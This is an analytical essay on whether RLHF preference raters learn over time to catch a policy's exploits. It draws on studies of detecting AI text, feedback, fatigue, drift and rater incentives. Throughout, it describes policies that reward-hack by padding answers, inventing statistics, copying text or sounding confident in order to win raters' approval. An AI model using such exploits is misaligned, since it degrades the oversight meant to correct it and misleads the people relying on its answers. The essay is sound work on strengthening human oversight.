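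Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They took passages from a varied collection of Czech texts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. They showed 254 native speakers pairs of extracts of about 100 words, one from the original and one from GPT-4o's continuation. Participants chose the extract they found easier to read, guessed which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from one to seven.

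After each pair, a randomly assigned group of participants saw both extracts again with the authors marked, so they learned the right answer. The others saw only their overall results at the end. Everyone judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy rose with practice only in the feedback group, where each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. Centring that slope on the group's average gives an estimate of about 55% correct on the first pair and 74% on the last. The measured curve was much rougher because each point comes from about 127 answers, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half of the session.

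A typical member of the feedback group made about six mistakes, so about six corrections and eleven confirmations were enough to produce an average advantage of about ten percentage points, even though nobody had told participants what to look for. Participants who saw seventeen pairs without feedback did not measurably improve, which fits Kahneman and Klein's point that exposure alone does not guarantee skill.

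Feedback also weakened participants' tendency to assume, mistakenly, that the more readable extract was the human one. They found GPT-4o's extract easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher when the human extract was the more readable one. With feedback, they were about three and a half times higher, so one session reduced the Czech participants' habit without removing it. A preference rater who trusts fluent answers has a similar habit.

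The two groups were about equally confident on average. Participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, and at the top of the scale they were right less than half the time. Those with feedback were right much more often when they were most confident. Better-calibrated confidence would be useful to a rater even if she couldn't always spot the worse answer, because she would know when to look something up.

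The session was short, and the researchers report no later test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted a week. Participants were mostly in their twenties and well educated, and the researchers excluded 33 people who failed the attention checks. The same feedback would probably help a hurried workforce less.

Feedback alone was not enough in an earlier study, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). University students played a game in which most passages began with human sentences and then switched to sentences from a language model, usually a version of GPT-2. Players read one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the switch. After each round they saw who had written every sentence. They earned five points for stopping at the right sentence, fewer for stopping late and none for stopping early.

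Students in one section of the course received basic instructions and a fixed amount of extra credit. Students in the other section earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide with annotated examples of model errors. Their scores rose with the number of rounds played (a correlation of 0.42). Scores in the fixed-credit section stayed flat (−0.06), although those students also saw the right answer after every round.

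The design can't separate the effect of the guide from the effect of the incentive. On the exit survey, the best predictor of a student's score was whether they said they had read the guide, but keener students may have been more likely to read it. Weaker players may also have stopped sooner, which would have raised the average without anyone learning. Some students also exploited the points system by always choosing the last sentence, which earned credit without effort, and the researchers had to filter out their answers.

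Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tested training on a similar task in 2021. According to Milička and colleagues, some people received instructions about useful and misleading cues, some received examples with the cues explained, and others compared a pair of labelled texts. All three methods improved performance, but only training with examples had a significant effect. Dugan and colleagues report that people in Clark's study identified GPT-2's text with at most 62% accuracy and did no better than chance on GPT-3's. Training raised their accuracy on GPT-3 to only about 55%.

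Some people now do far better without training from researchers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers on Upwork $2 an article to judge non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words, half written by people and half by AI. In the first batch of 60, five annotators who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Four annotators who did not caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half. Over five batches, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles.

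Russell and colleagues' sample is small and selected for success, because they looked for four more people with a similar background after one frequent user did extremely well in a first trial. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did, but they asked about any use of language models, whereas Russell and colleagues' frequent users worked with AI prose for editing, copywriting and similar tasks. The English articles were also much longer than the Czech extracts, so they contained more clues.

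None of the nine annotators received feedback during the study, but people who write with a chatbot get a kind of feedback because they know which text it wrote. Each reply is a correctly labelled example of AI text, and someone who edits such text every day can collect hundreds in a few months. One expert had noticed that AI articles often contain people called Emily or Sarah, and one of those names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude.

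Such expertise can fail suddenly when the model changes. One of the five experts caught 93.3% of the articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same expert caught none. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The other four still caught at least 86% in each of these batches, and the majority vote remained nearly perfect because the experts relied on different clues.

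### Recognising a style and catching a wrong answer

Preference raters know, or can safely assume, that the outputs they compare come from AI models, so recognising AI text doesn't help them choose between two outputs. They have to notice which answer is worse, and a policy's right and wrong answers tend to share the same vocabulary, sentence patterns and tone. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important cue for their annotators. Their experts could tell whether a person or an AI had written an article without knowing whether its claims were true.

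The two skills also need different feedback. People learn what AI text looks like just by using chatbots. To learn what wrong answers look like, a rater has to find out which answers were wrong, and somebody must work that out for each example. A rater who judges 2,000 comparisons might therefore become excellent at recognising the policy's style while learning almost nothing about its errors.

The recipes in Dugan and colleagues' game tested something closer to catching errors. Players found them easier than stories or news articles. When players flagged a recipe, they cited a failure of common sense 26% of the time, compared with 10% for news and for stories. They knew how cooking works and could check each recipe against the ingredient list at its start, so they could notice a step that added cream when the list had none. GPT-2 made many such errors, but a rater today would need to check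 for much subtler ones.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a New York University study in which 19 people judged answers to hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In one arrangement, a "consultant" who had read the story tried to persuade the judge of one of two answers, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions and see short quotations from the story. After each case, participants filled in a form that asked the judge to explain why they had been right or wrong.

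Judges were right in 74% of the cases with a human consultant. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. These figures don't show whether the judges were improving, because the researchers don't report accuracy by experience. The judges also had little practice at this task. Dividing the 96 consultations evenly among 19 people gives about five each, and the consultant would have been defending a wrong answer in only two or three of them.

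The team met regularly to review the cases that had gone wrong. The resulting advice was mostly about how to get more evidence, such as asking for the text around a quotation or for arguments against the other answer. Judges also learned tricks for GPT-4, which sometimes played the consultant. If they asked it to summarise the whole story, it might give away the answer it was supposed to argue against. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer, which the researchers attribute to its weakness at arguing convincingly for false claims. Tricks that depend on this weakness may stop working once training has made the model more persuasive.

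The researchers also classified the judges' mistakes by cause, sometimes assigning several causes to one mistake. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultations, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8%. When a second person argued for the other answer and could point out what the first had left out, judges were right 84% of the time.

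This comparison is discouraging for most preference raters. Practice can teach them to ask for evidence, but when rating responses they usually can't question the author or call on an opponent, so they must find the missing evidence themselves. Practice would help most with mistakes caused by style, which made up a small share of the judges' errors.

### Cues that are right only most of the time

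Many exploits rely on features that are often good signs, such as length or a confident tone. A rater must learn how often such a feature accompanies good output, which usually takes many more examples than learning a simple rule.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) studied a different task, in which participants used explanations of an AI system's decisions to predict those decisions. They made 20 training predictions with feedback after each one, then 20 without feedback. The explanations were always correct for one group and correct 85%, 70% or 55% of the time for the others. The group with fully correct explanations was clearly more accurate than chance by the seventh prediction. Accuracy in each of the other groups was indistinguishable from chance throughout the training.

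The 85% group did slightly better than the two groups below it towards the end, so it may have been learning slowly. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and a larger group or longer session might have revealed a small gain. But making the cue wrong about one time in seven was enough to hide any learning over 20 trials.

A rater learning about length could have even more trouble. Suppose longer answers are better in 60% of the comparisons on her project, and a reviewer checks five random comparisons in which the answers differ in length. About 32% of the time, the shorter answer will by chance be better in most of those five. She would then see evidence that length is a bad sign, when it is a mildly good one. With 17 checked comparisons, this would still happen about 20% of the time.

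The problem gets worse if the reviewer looks only for encounters with the exploit, because in all of them the longer answer will have won undeserved approval. A rater who hears about five of these might reasonably conclude that she should prefer shorter answers. That rule would make her wrong 60% of the time on this project, so corrections about an exploit need to include examples in which the same feature is a sign of quality.

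### Training crowdworkers

Experiments on crowdworkers have a setting closer to paid rating, but most test whether people produce better work, not whether they catch bad work. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked workers to review six products they owned. Some received no immediate feedback, some assessed their own reviews, and others received an expert's assessment. Both kinds of assessment led to better reviews overall and to improvement from one review to the next. Workers who received expert assessments also revised their work more.

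This result is encouraging because six reviews is close to the five corrections worked out earlier. But the workers were learning to meet a stated standard, such as including enough detail, which they could apply to every review. A rater learning to spot a rare exploit can apply the lesson only when the exploit appears. Self-assessment also helped the workers, which suggests that part of the gain came from reminding them what a good review contains. A written checklist could do the same for raters without anyone having to catch their mistakes.

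*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of training people to solve difficult web search problems. Showing them an expert's solution worked best on nearly every measure. In a second experiment, workers checked other workers' solutions. This could be even more effective than reading expert examples if they checked only solutions above a certain length.

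Both studies suggest that a platform could prepare raters for exploits before live work by having them study examples with explanations or judge other people's work. This agrees with Clark's finding that examples helped most in detecting AI text. But somebody must choose the examples. Doroudi and colleagues could use length to pick useful solutions because longer solutions in their task tended to contain more of the reasoning. If a policy had learned to pad its answers, the same filter would select examples of the exploit.

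*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested whether people learn from the quality of the AI output they review. Annotators checked suggestions that an AI system had already entered for tables of emissions data, and the researchers varied how accurate the suggestions were on the first three screens. Poor early suggestions did not make annotators noticeably more careful on the next seven screens, and good ones did not make them more trusting.

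Requiring annotators to make corrections raised their overall accuracy from 66% to 68%, a small but statistically significant gain. Among annotators who answered a survey about AI, the half who liked AI least were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors. That association doesn't show that making people suspicious would improve their work, but it suggests that the beliefs a rater starts with can affect her errors more than what she sees on three screens.

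### Targets that seldom appear

A rater who has learned what an exploit looks like still has to notice it among ordinary outputs. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, partly because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are usually absent. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

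In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues explained the effect as a change in people's standard for deciding whether a target is present. People who rarely find a target become readier to decide that there isn't one, even though the tools were no harder to see when they were rare. The researchers tried several ways of getting people to use a better standard, and most failed.

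Brief practice improved people's standard for reporting targets. The researchers interrupted the ordinary search with short periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback on their answers. When people went back to images in which targets were rare and nobody told them about their errors, they kept the better standard for a while. They had learned how willing they should be to report a target, but nothing new about what one looked like.

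Rating platforms could copy this method by giving raters twenty comparisons that contain a known exploit, each followed by an explanation. This would take about an hour at three minutes per comparison. Raters could repeat the exercise every week or two, and one hour would give them more corrected encounters with exploits than ten weeks of random checks at the rates assumed earlier. The platform would have to include enough sound answers that look similar. A burst of practice that makes people readier to report a target also tends to make them report targets that aren't there, so raters might otherwise start rejecting good answers for sounding confident.

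The comparison with visual search has limits. People in these experiments knew what they were looking for, and the target was clear once they found it. A preference rater is choosing the better answer and may not think of herself as searching for anything. The experiments suggest she would miss a larger share of exploits if they appeared in 5% of her comparisons than if they appeared in half, but we can't apply the percentages for tools to persuasive text.

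### Phishing training at a health system

For years, companies have tried to correct employees' mistakes during ordinary work by sending them simulated phishing emails, which imitate the fraudulent messages criminals use to steal passwords, and showing training material to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large US health system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated campaigns and compared employees who received training after they clicked with employees who received none.

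Trained employees failed later phishing simulations only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the organisation's annual security course and how likely they were to fail. Failure rates varied far more with the content of the email. About 2% of recipients clicked a link about updating an email password, while about 31% clicked one about a change to the holiday policy.

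In about three quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training, often closing the page at once. Employees who completed an interactive version with questions were 19% less likely to fail later simulations, but people who choose to finish security training may be more careful with email anyway. With some of the other material, people who completed more sessions were more likely to fail afterwards. Only people who clicked on a simulated phishing email received training, so those who received the most were also those who fell for the emails most often.

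This trial resembles a rater's situation more closely than the laboratory studies do. Hospital staff received corrections weeks apart, in the middle of other work, and had little reason to study them. Each campaign also used a different lure, much as successive policies may use different exploits. However, judging outputs is a preference rater's job, so raters may attend more closely to corrections than hospital staff did, particularly if the platform pays them for the time it takes.

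### What five corrections could teach

By the earlier calculation, a rater would get five corrected encounters in 2,000 comparisons. The table compares that figure with the amount of practice in the experiments that tested feedback.

| Setting | Practice with feedback | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech speakers detecting AI text (Milička and colleagues) | 17 pairs in one session | 65.1% correct, against 55.4% without feedback | No later test reported |
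| Students finding where AI text begins (Dugan and colleagues) | Dozens of rounds | Scores rose only in the section with a guide and credit for points | No later test reported |
| People predicting an AI's decisions (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*) | 20 predictions | Above chance by the seventh, but only when the cue was always right | A further 20 predictions without feedback, straight afterwards |
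| Workers writing reviews (Dow and colleagues) | Six reviews | Better reviews, improving over time | Not measured beyond the six |
| Health system staff (Ho and colleagues) | At most ten simulated campaigns over eight months | Failures about 1.7 points lower | Measured within the eight months |
| Preference rater in the earlier example | Five checked encounters in ten weeks | Nobody has measured it | Nobody has measured it |

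At the rates in that example, a rater would need 6,800 comparisons, or 34 weeks at 200 a week, to receive as much feedback on one exploit as the Czech participants received in a single session. Anthropic's most prolific workers, with about 6,500 comparisons each, could have come close if the exploit had stayed the same and someone had been checking for it. Most of the other raters in the published datasets could not have come close even under those conditions.

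If five pieces of feedback helped a rater as much as five pairs helped participants in the Czech experiment, she would go from about 55% correct to about 61%. That is probably optimistic, because the Czech participants got feedback minutes apart and it was always correct, while the rater would get hers about two weeks apart from reviewers who might have fallen for the exploit themselves.

Raters need less practice to catch some exploits than these averages suggest, because they only have to learn a particular step, such as searching the source for a quotation, trying a program on awkward inputs or checking a summary for copied sentences. One explained example might be enough to teach each step, and five would give them a few reminders.

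Learning to spot the distinctive habits of one policy is harder but still plausible. A policy might end weak answers with the same sort of summary, or cite studies in a telltale form whenever it makes them up. Learning such a pattern is much like learning to recognise AI text, which took the Czech participants more than five trials. A rater could learn faster if an explained correction told her what to look for than if she had to find the cues herself. She would lose the benefit when a new model dropped the habit, and might do worse than before if she had come to treat its absence as a sign of quality, as the annotator whom o1-pro misled did with slang.

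Five corrections are too few to teach a rater how often length, bold text, assertive tone or agreement with the user is a good sign. They could make her more cautious in general, which may be useful on a project where most raters are not cautious enough, but she could not tell from her own corrections whether she had become too cautious. Developers can measure such a bias across thousands of comparisons and tell raters about it directly, as OpenAI did with length when its labelers judged book summaries.

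This kind of practice hardly reduces errors that come from missing knowledge, because each correction teaches only one fact. A rater who learns the answer to the rice question will get that question right the next time, but she still can't tell whether a confident claim about a drug interaction or a tax deadline is true.

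## Fatigue, drift and shortcuts

Over ten weeks of comparisons, a rater can learn, but she can also get tired and bored. A tired rater reads less of each answer and relies more on what she can see at a glance, such as length, headings and a confident tone, which many exploits use. She may also get used to the policy's habits, so that if most outputs cite statistics, an answer full of them stops looking suspicious. Eventually she may work out which of her mistakes the platform detects and stop trying to avoid the others.

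Nobody appears to have measured how much more often exploits fool preference raters as the raters work longer. Most of the evidence is about how consistently annotators label texts or images over time, which is related to how easily a persuasive answer fools them but not the same.

### How often people repeat their own judgments

Repeated items can expose careless raters and show how consistent each person's judgments are over time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) recommend that researchers who build language datasets measure this consistency as well as agreement between people, and note that researchers hardly ever report it.

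The few published figures come from very different tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a Latin expert marked the grammar of medieval documents in which the same stock phrases recurred weeks or months later. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, marking some as annoying, and each unknowingly judged 80 of them twice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled the same 30 dialogues again about three weeks later.

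| Task | People | Agreement with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latin grammar | 1 | 99% to 100% of decisions |
| News topics | 1 | alpha of about 0.80 |
| Contrasting phrases | 2 | 76% and 84% of repeated items |
| Social influence techniques | 25 | alpha of 0.44 on average |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The Latin figure is an upper bound, since consistency is easiest on repeated phrases. Choosing the better of two open-ended answers probably belongs closer to the bottom of the table, because raters have no rulebook that settles most cases.

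People change their minds so often that a changed choice is weak evidence of learning. A rater who reverses a choice weeks later may have learned something, or may, like many people, just give different answers on different days.

### Minutes, days and weeks

People speed up quickly at the start of a session. In the data behind *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time annotators spent on each tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets and then levelled off, probably because they were getting used to the task rather than tiring. The data also showed possible signs of fatigue later on, so the researchers left out the later tweets.

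The order of items can also change a judgment. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after several highly subjective texts in a row, noticed giving the next text a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, and the size of the effect wasn't measured, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of product reviews, emotional intensity and hate speech. A preference rater who has just read several boastful answers might find a mildly boastful one restrained. Comparing two outputs gives the rater some protection, because both follow the same earlier answers.

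An annotator's standards can also shift between days. One of the two annotators of contrasting phrases marked 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standards did not drift gradually. The team had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, and knowing the early results may have influenced the annotator.

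The evidence on drift over several weeks conflicts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate over about two months. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. With five labels, these values mean that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

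Part of the pattern looks like students labelling without much attention. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is only a mild warning sign, because randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6 even if everyone labelled carefully. Speed explained little. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but it fell most while agreement was steady, and agreement fell most sharply after the speed had levelled off. Tweet length also made almost no difference.

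The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. But the gaps also grew from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of weeks of work. The students were supposed to work independently, but the logs can't show whether those labelling at the same time talked to each other. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that deadlines and exam preparation led the students to spread their work out. Raters who fit comparisons around another job may face similar pressure.

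A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), analysed nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers who repeated the same tasks for weeks or months, and found that the quality of their work was extremely stable. The researchers also ran an experiment that varied the quality required for work to be accepted. Workers above the threshold carried on as before, while those below it tended to leave instead of improving. A worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their long-term quality.

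This is good evidence that long service doesn't wear annotators down, at least among those who choose to stay. It is also discouraging about learning, since the same workers did not get noticeably better. The study predates RLHF, and a stable average could hide annotators' growing weakness for one particular trick.

The 25 people labelling social influence seem to have improved. In the second round, they took an average of 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and felt more certain. They also described the consequences of the influence more fully, especially if they were experts. An AI model given 30 of the labelled dialogues as examples matched the annotators' labels on other dialogues slightly better when the examples came from the second round (a similarity of 0.536 against 0.521).

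The gain is small, and Markiewicz and colleagues had no correct answers to check the labels against. The same people labeled the other dialogues after a session that clarified the instructions, so the later examples may have matched better because they reflected the same understanding of the task. Annotators kept only 65% of their technique labels from one round to the next, with about 75% kept for flattery but 41% for "liking". They also found the second round more tiring, with an average workload score of 60.6 against 50.8, so annotators can evidently grow more tired even as they learn.

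### Scores that drift with the policy

Before settling on comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked labelers to score each output from 1 to 10. They report that scores tended to drift during training as labelers adjusted to the policy's changing outputs, but they don't say by how much or in which direction. Good labelers also often used the scale differently from each other, and when most scores were 7 or 8, labelers could fool the quality filter with simple strategies.

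The drift could be adaptation, if labelers had begun to see through something the policy was doing. It could also be a moving standard. A teacher whose class improves may start giving a 6 to essays that once earned a 7, without having become any better at spotting plagiarism. A developer could tell these apart by showing labelers some old outputs again and calculating

adaptation = (change in score for ordinary outputs) − (change in score for outputs with the exploit)

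Suppose ordinary and copied outputs both earned a 7 at the start. If ordinary outputs later earn a 6 and copied ones a 4, copied outputs have fallen 2 points further, and labelers have turned against copying in particular. If both later earn a 6, the difference is zero, and labelers have only become stricter overall. The 2019 paper reports no such test. Since the same project's labelers kept rewarding copied summaries when they made comparisons, a change in their overall standard seems the more likely explanation.

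Comparisons remove this kind of drift, because a rater who becomes stricter with both outputs still prefers the same one. They do not correct for changes in what she values. If she gets so used to invented statistics that they no longer bother her, she will choose differently between an answer that has them and one that doesn't.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Inconsistent raters may also skew a dataset's verdicts in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, although some of the paired PluriHarms prompts differed enough to deserve different scores.

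Some of the contradictions are hard to excuse. One person in PRISM scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Someone else scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the identical response different scores, and judged that in 25 the content gave no real basis for a preference.

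PluriHarms is the only source for the finding that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The finding concerns harm scores, so we can't infer from it how many choices between two answers would change. The verdicts changed because the more consistent half of annotators scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Part of that gap could arise because annotators who score nearly everything above 90 have little room to be inconsistent. Without an outside standard of harm, we can't tell which verdicts were right.

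Inattention may explain some of this inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues found it even among people who had passed attention checks. Annotators' backgrounds and personalities predicted almost none of it, so it is hard to screen for in advance. The analysis did not measure fatigue or tenure, but it suggests that the inconsistency can't be treated as random noise that averages out. This matters if tired raters lean towards the same kinds of answer.

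### The rater-state hypothesis

Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who spend weeks on distressing material under pressure might come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Developers could then misread the raters' need for comfort as a judgment about quality. The paper contains no measurements of raters. The cited evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that the strain carries over into preference comparisons.

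The mathematics of the proposal is simple. If a share f of the judgments come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance becomes

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the chance without the effect. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, which are illustrative figures, an even contest becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this will score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher. With β at 0.2, as in the rice example, training would then multiply the odds of that answer by about 1.8.

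Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, just as a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. If raters' judgments are also correlated, because they share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts, having many raters makes the results look more precise than they are. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a modest correlation provide about as much independent information as 48.

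Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also set out an audit plan with five predictions. The most direct is that a rater favors validating answers more the longer she has been exposed to distressing content. Testing this requires a record of each rater's choices in order, linked to what she had seen before, which outsiders rarely have. Public preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and usually omit workload, breaks and earlier tasks. Outsiders can test the other predictions, which concern how finished models respond to people in distress. But a model's warmth could also come from a deliberate design choice, so even a positive result would be weak evidence about the raters.

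The same missing records also prevent researchers from measuring learning. Without knowing which rater made which choice, they can't track how one person responds to an exploit from the first encounter to the fiftieth.

### Pay per task and quick cues

A rater can take shortcuts even when she isn't tired. Suppose a platform pays $1 per comparison, and she can judge by tone and layout in three minutes or check the claims in ten. The quick method earns her $20 an hour and the careful one $6. Over 2,000 comparisons, careful checking takes her an extra 233 hours and, at the rates assumed earlier, saves her from at most five corrections. Under these terms, she learns to be quick. A strict time limit has a similar effect on raters paid by the hour, because it leaves them no time to check the claims.

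The 2019 summarisation project also needed Scale AI to return labels quickly, because policy training paused whenever the supply fell behind. This pressure would have suited labelers who used copying as a quick check. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to keep label quality high over a long period, and often discovered a decline only after training had finished.

The quality checks also became easier to recognise. Scale AI mixed in test items made from the original model's outputs. At first these looked like the other items, but once the policy had changed, a labeler could in principle tell them apart. Labelers who had been on the project for a while would have been best placed to notice and could have saved their effort for the tests, though the paper doesn't report that anyone did.

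### Handing the judgment to a chatbot

The quickest shortcut is to paste both answers into a chatbot and record its choice. The dismissals of OpenAI contractors show that some people on such projects give part of their work to chatbots, but there is no public estimate of the share of preference raters who do. Firms can dismiss only the people they catch, and one worker's impression that dismissals happen constantly doesn't establish how common the practice is.

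Such a rater gets little practice, because she doesn't weigh the answers herself when the chatbot chooses. In the earlier case, a rater had 100 encounters in 2,000 comparisons, and 5% of them were corrected. If a chatbot makes 80% of her choices, she judges only 20 of those encounters herself and can expect one correction on her own judgment. She could still learn something from the other four corrections, which concern the chatbot's mistakes, but they don't address her own reasoning, and a rater in a hurry has little reason to study them. If she uses the chatbot only for long or technical answers, she also misses the cases where invented evidence is most likely.

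A rater who has a language model do her labeling could look reliable on ordinary quality checks. Researchers had a person and GPT-4o each sort news topics twice. GPT-4o agreed with its earlier labels at an alpha of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the person. A platform that tests raters by repeating items would reward that consistency.

Unusually consistent labels could also be a sign that a rater used a chatbot. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared how one expert and several language models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function. When the expert repeated the task months later, the boundaries were much the same but the names differed. The models showed no such regular pattern. Shvets suggests suspecting supposedly human labels that are as stable as the boundaries. However, the test is based on one reader, and the Latin expert's near-perfect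 consistency shows that people can be just as steady when the rules are strict. A platform would need to know how much its own raters normally vary before accusing anyone.

### Telling fatigue from learning

Fatigue, learning and changes in raters' standards should produce different patterns in the ratings. The effects of fatigue should build up during a shift and mostly disappear after a night's sleep or a weekend, unless it has turned into lasting boredom, while the effects of learning should persist. Raters' standards should shift with changes in the outputs they see, regardless of the time of day.

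To separate them, a developer could regularly slip in comparisons that contain a known exploit, along with similar ones where the same feature is a sign of quality, and fit a model such as

log odds of choosing correctly = a + b × E − c × H + d

where a is the rater's starting ability, E is the number of corrected encounters she has had, H is the number of hours since her last long break, and d is an adjustment for the version of the policy she has been judging. A positive b would be evidence of learning and a positive c evidence of fatigue. The starting ability has to be specific to each rater. Otherwise the average will rise when weaker raters leave, as they did in Hata and colleagues' experiment, and look like learning.

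For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of raters who resist an exploit, a developer would need about 350 planted comparisons early in the project and as many late in it. A single rater would notice that many planted items, but 35 raters could each judge ten early and ten late. Platforms already record who made each choice and when, so the main work is writing the planted items.

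Timing is the harder problem. If the policy changes every week, raters gain experience as it changes, and a statistical model can't separate the two effects on their choices. Some raters would have to join late or keep judging an old version, so that people with different amounts of practice judged the same outputs.

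## Whether what some raters learn reaches the trained model

A rater who has learned to resist an exploit can change the trained model through her choices, but only if they carry enough weight against her colleagues' choices and her own earlier ones. She can also report what she has noticed, and if the project's staff act on it, the model can improve even when most raters have learned nothing.

### How many raters have been there long enough

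Suppose raters leave at a constant rate and the firm replaces everyone who goes. If half of any group of recruits leaves within h months, and learning to resist an exploit takes L months, the share of the pool that has been there long enough settles at

share past L = 2^(−L/h)

| Time for half of recruits to leave | Learning takes 1 month | Learning takes 3 months | Learning takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
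| 12 months | 94% | 84% | 63% |
| 3 months | 79% | 50% | 16% |
| 1 month | 50% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

At the rates assumed earlier, a rater would need 34 weeks, or roughly eight months, to get as much feedback on one exploit as the Czech participants got in one session. The surveys of data workers don't show which row fits preference raters.

These shares are upper limits, because some people will stay for L months without learning. The formula also describes a long-running pool, whereas on a ten-week project staffed with new recruits, nobody has been there for three months.

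Growth in the rater pool lowers the share further. If the pool doubles every d months, the exponent becomes −(L/h + L/d). GlobalLogic's team of super raters grew from 25 to almost 2,000 in about two years, so it doubled roughly every four months. With a half-life of 12 months and three months to learn, that growth would cut the share of raters past L from 84% to 50%.

Experienced raters have more influence if they also make more comparisons. If the 12.5% of raters who have worked for more than L months each make five times as many comparisons as a newcomer, they supply 42% of the labels. They may also need fewer than L months to learn, because they see each exploit more often.

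### What a partly adapted pool teaches the reward model

Suppose raters who have not adapted choose the exploit in 65% of encounters and adapted raters choose it in 35%. If adapted raters supply a share a of the labels on those encounters, the overall rate is

P(exploit chosen) = 0.65 × (1 − a) + 0.35 × a = 0.65 − 0.30a

The table shows the reward gap that fits each rate. The last column shows how often the policy would use the exploit after training if it started out using it in 20% of outputs, with β = 0.2 as in the rice example.

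| Labels from adapted raters | Exploit chosen | Reward gap in its favour | Outputs with the exploit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.62 | 85% |
| 25% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 75% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 100% | 35% | −0.62 | 1% |

The reward model favours the exploit until adapted raters supply half of the labels. Having them supply a quarter cuts the exploit's final share from 85% to 53%, but training still makes it more common than it was before. The threshold depends on how well they have learned. If adapted raters chose the exploit only 5% of the time, a quarter of the labels would be enough to cancel the bias.

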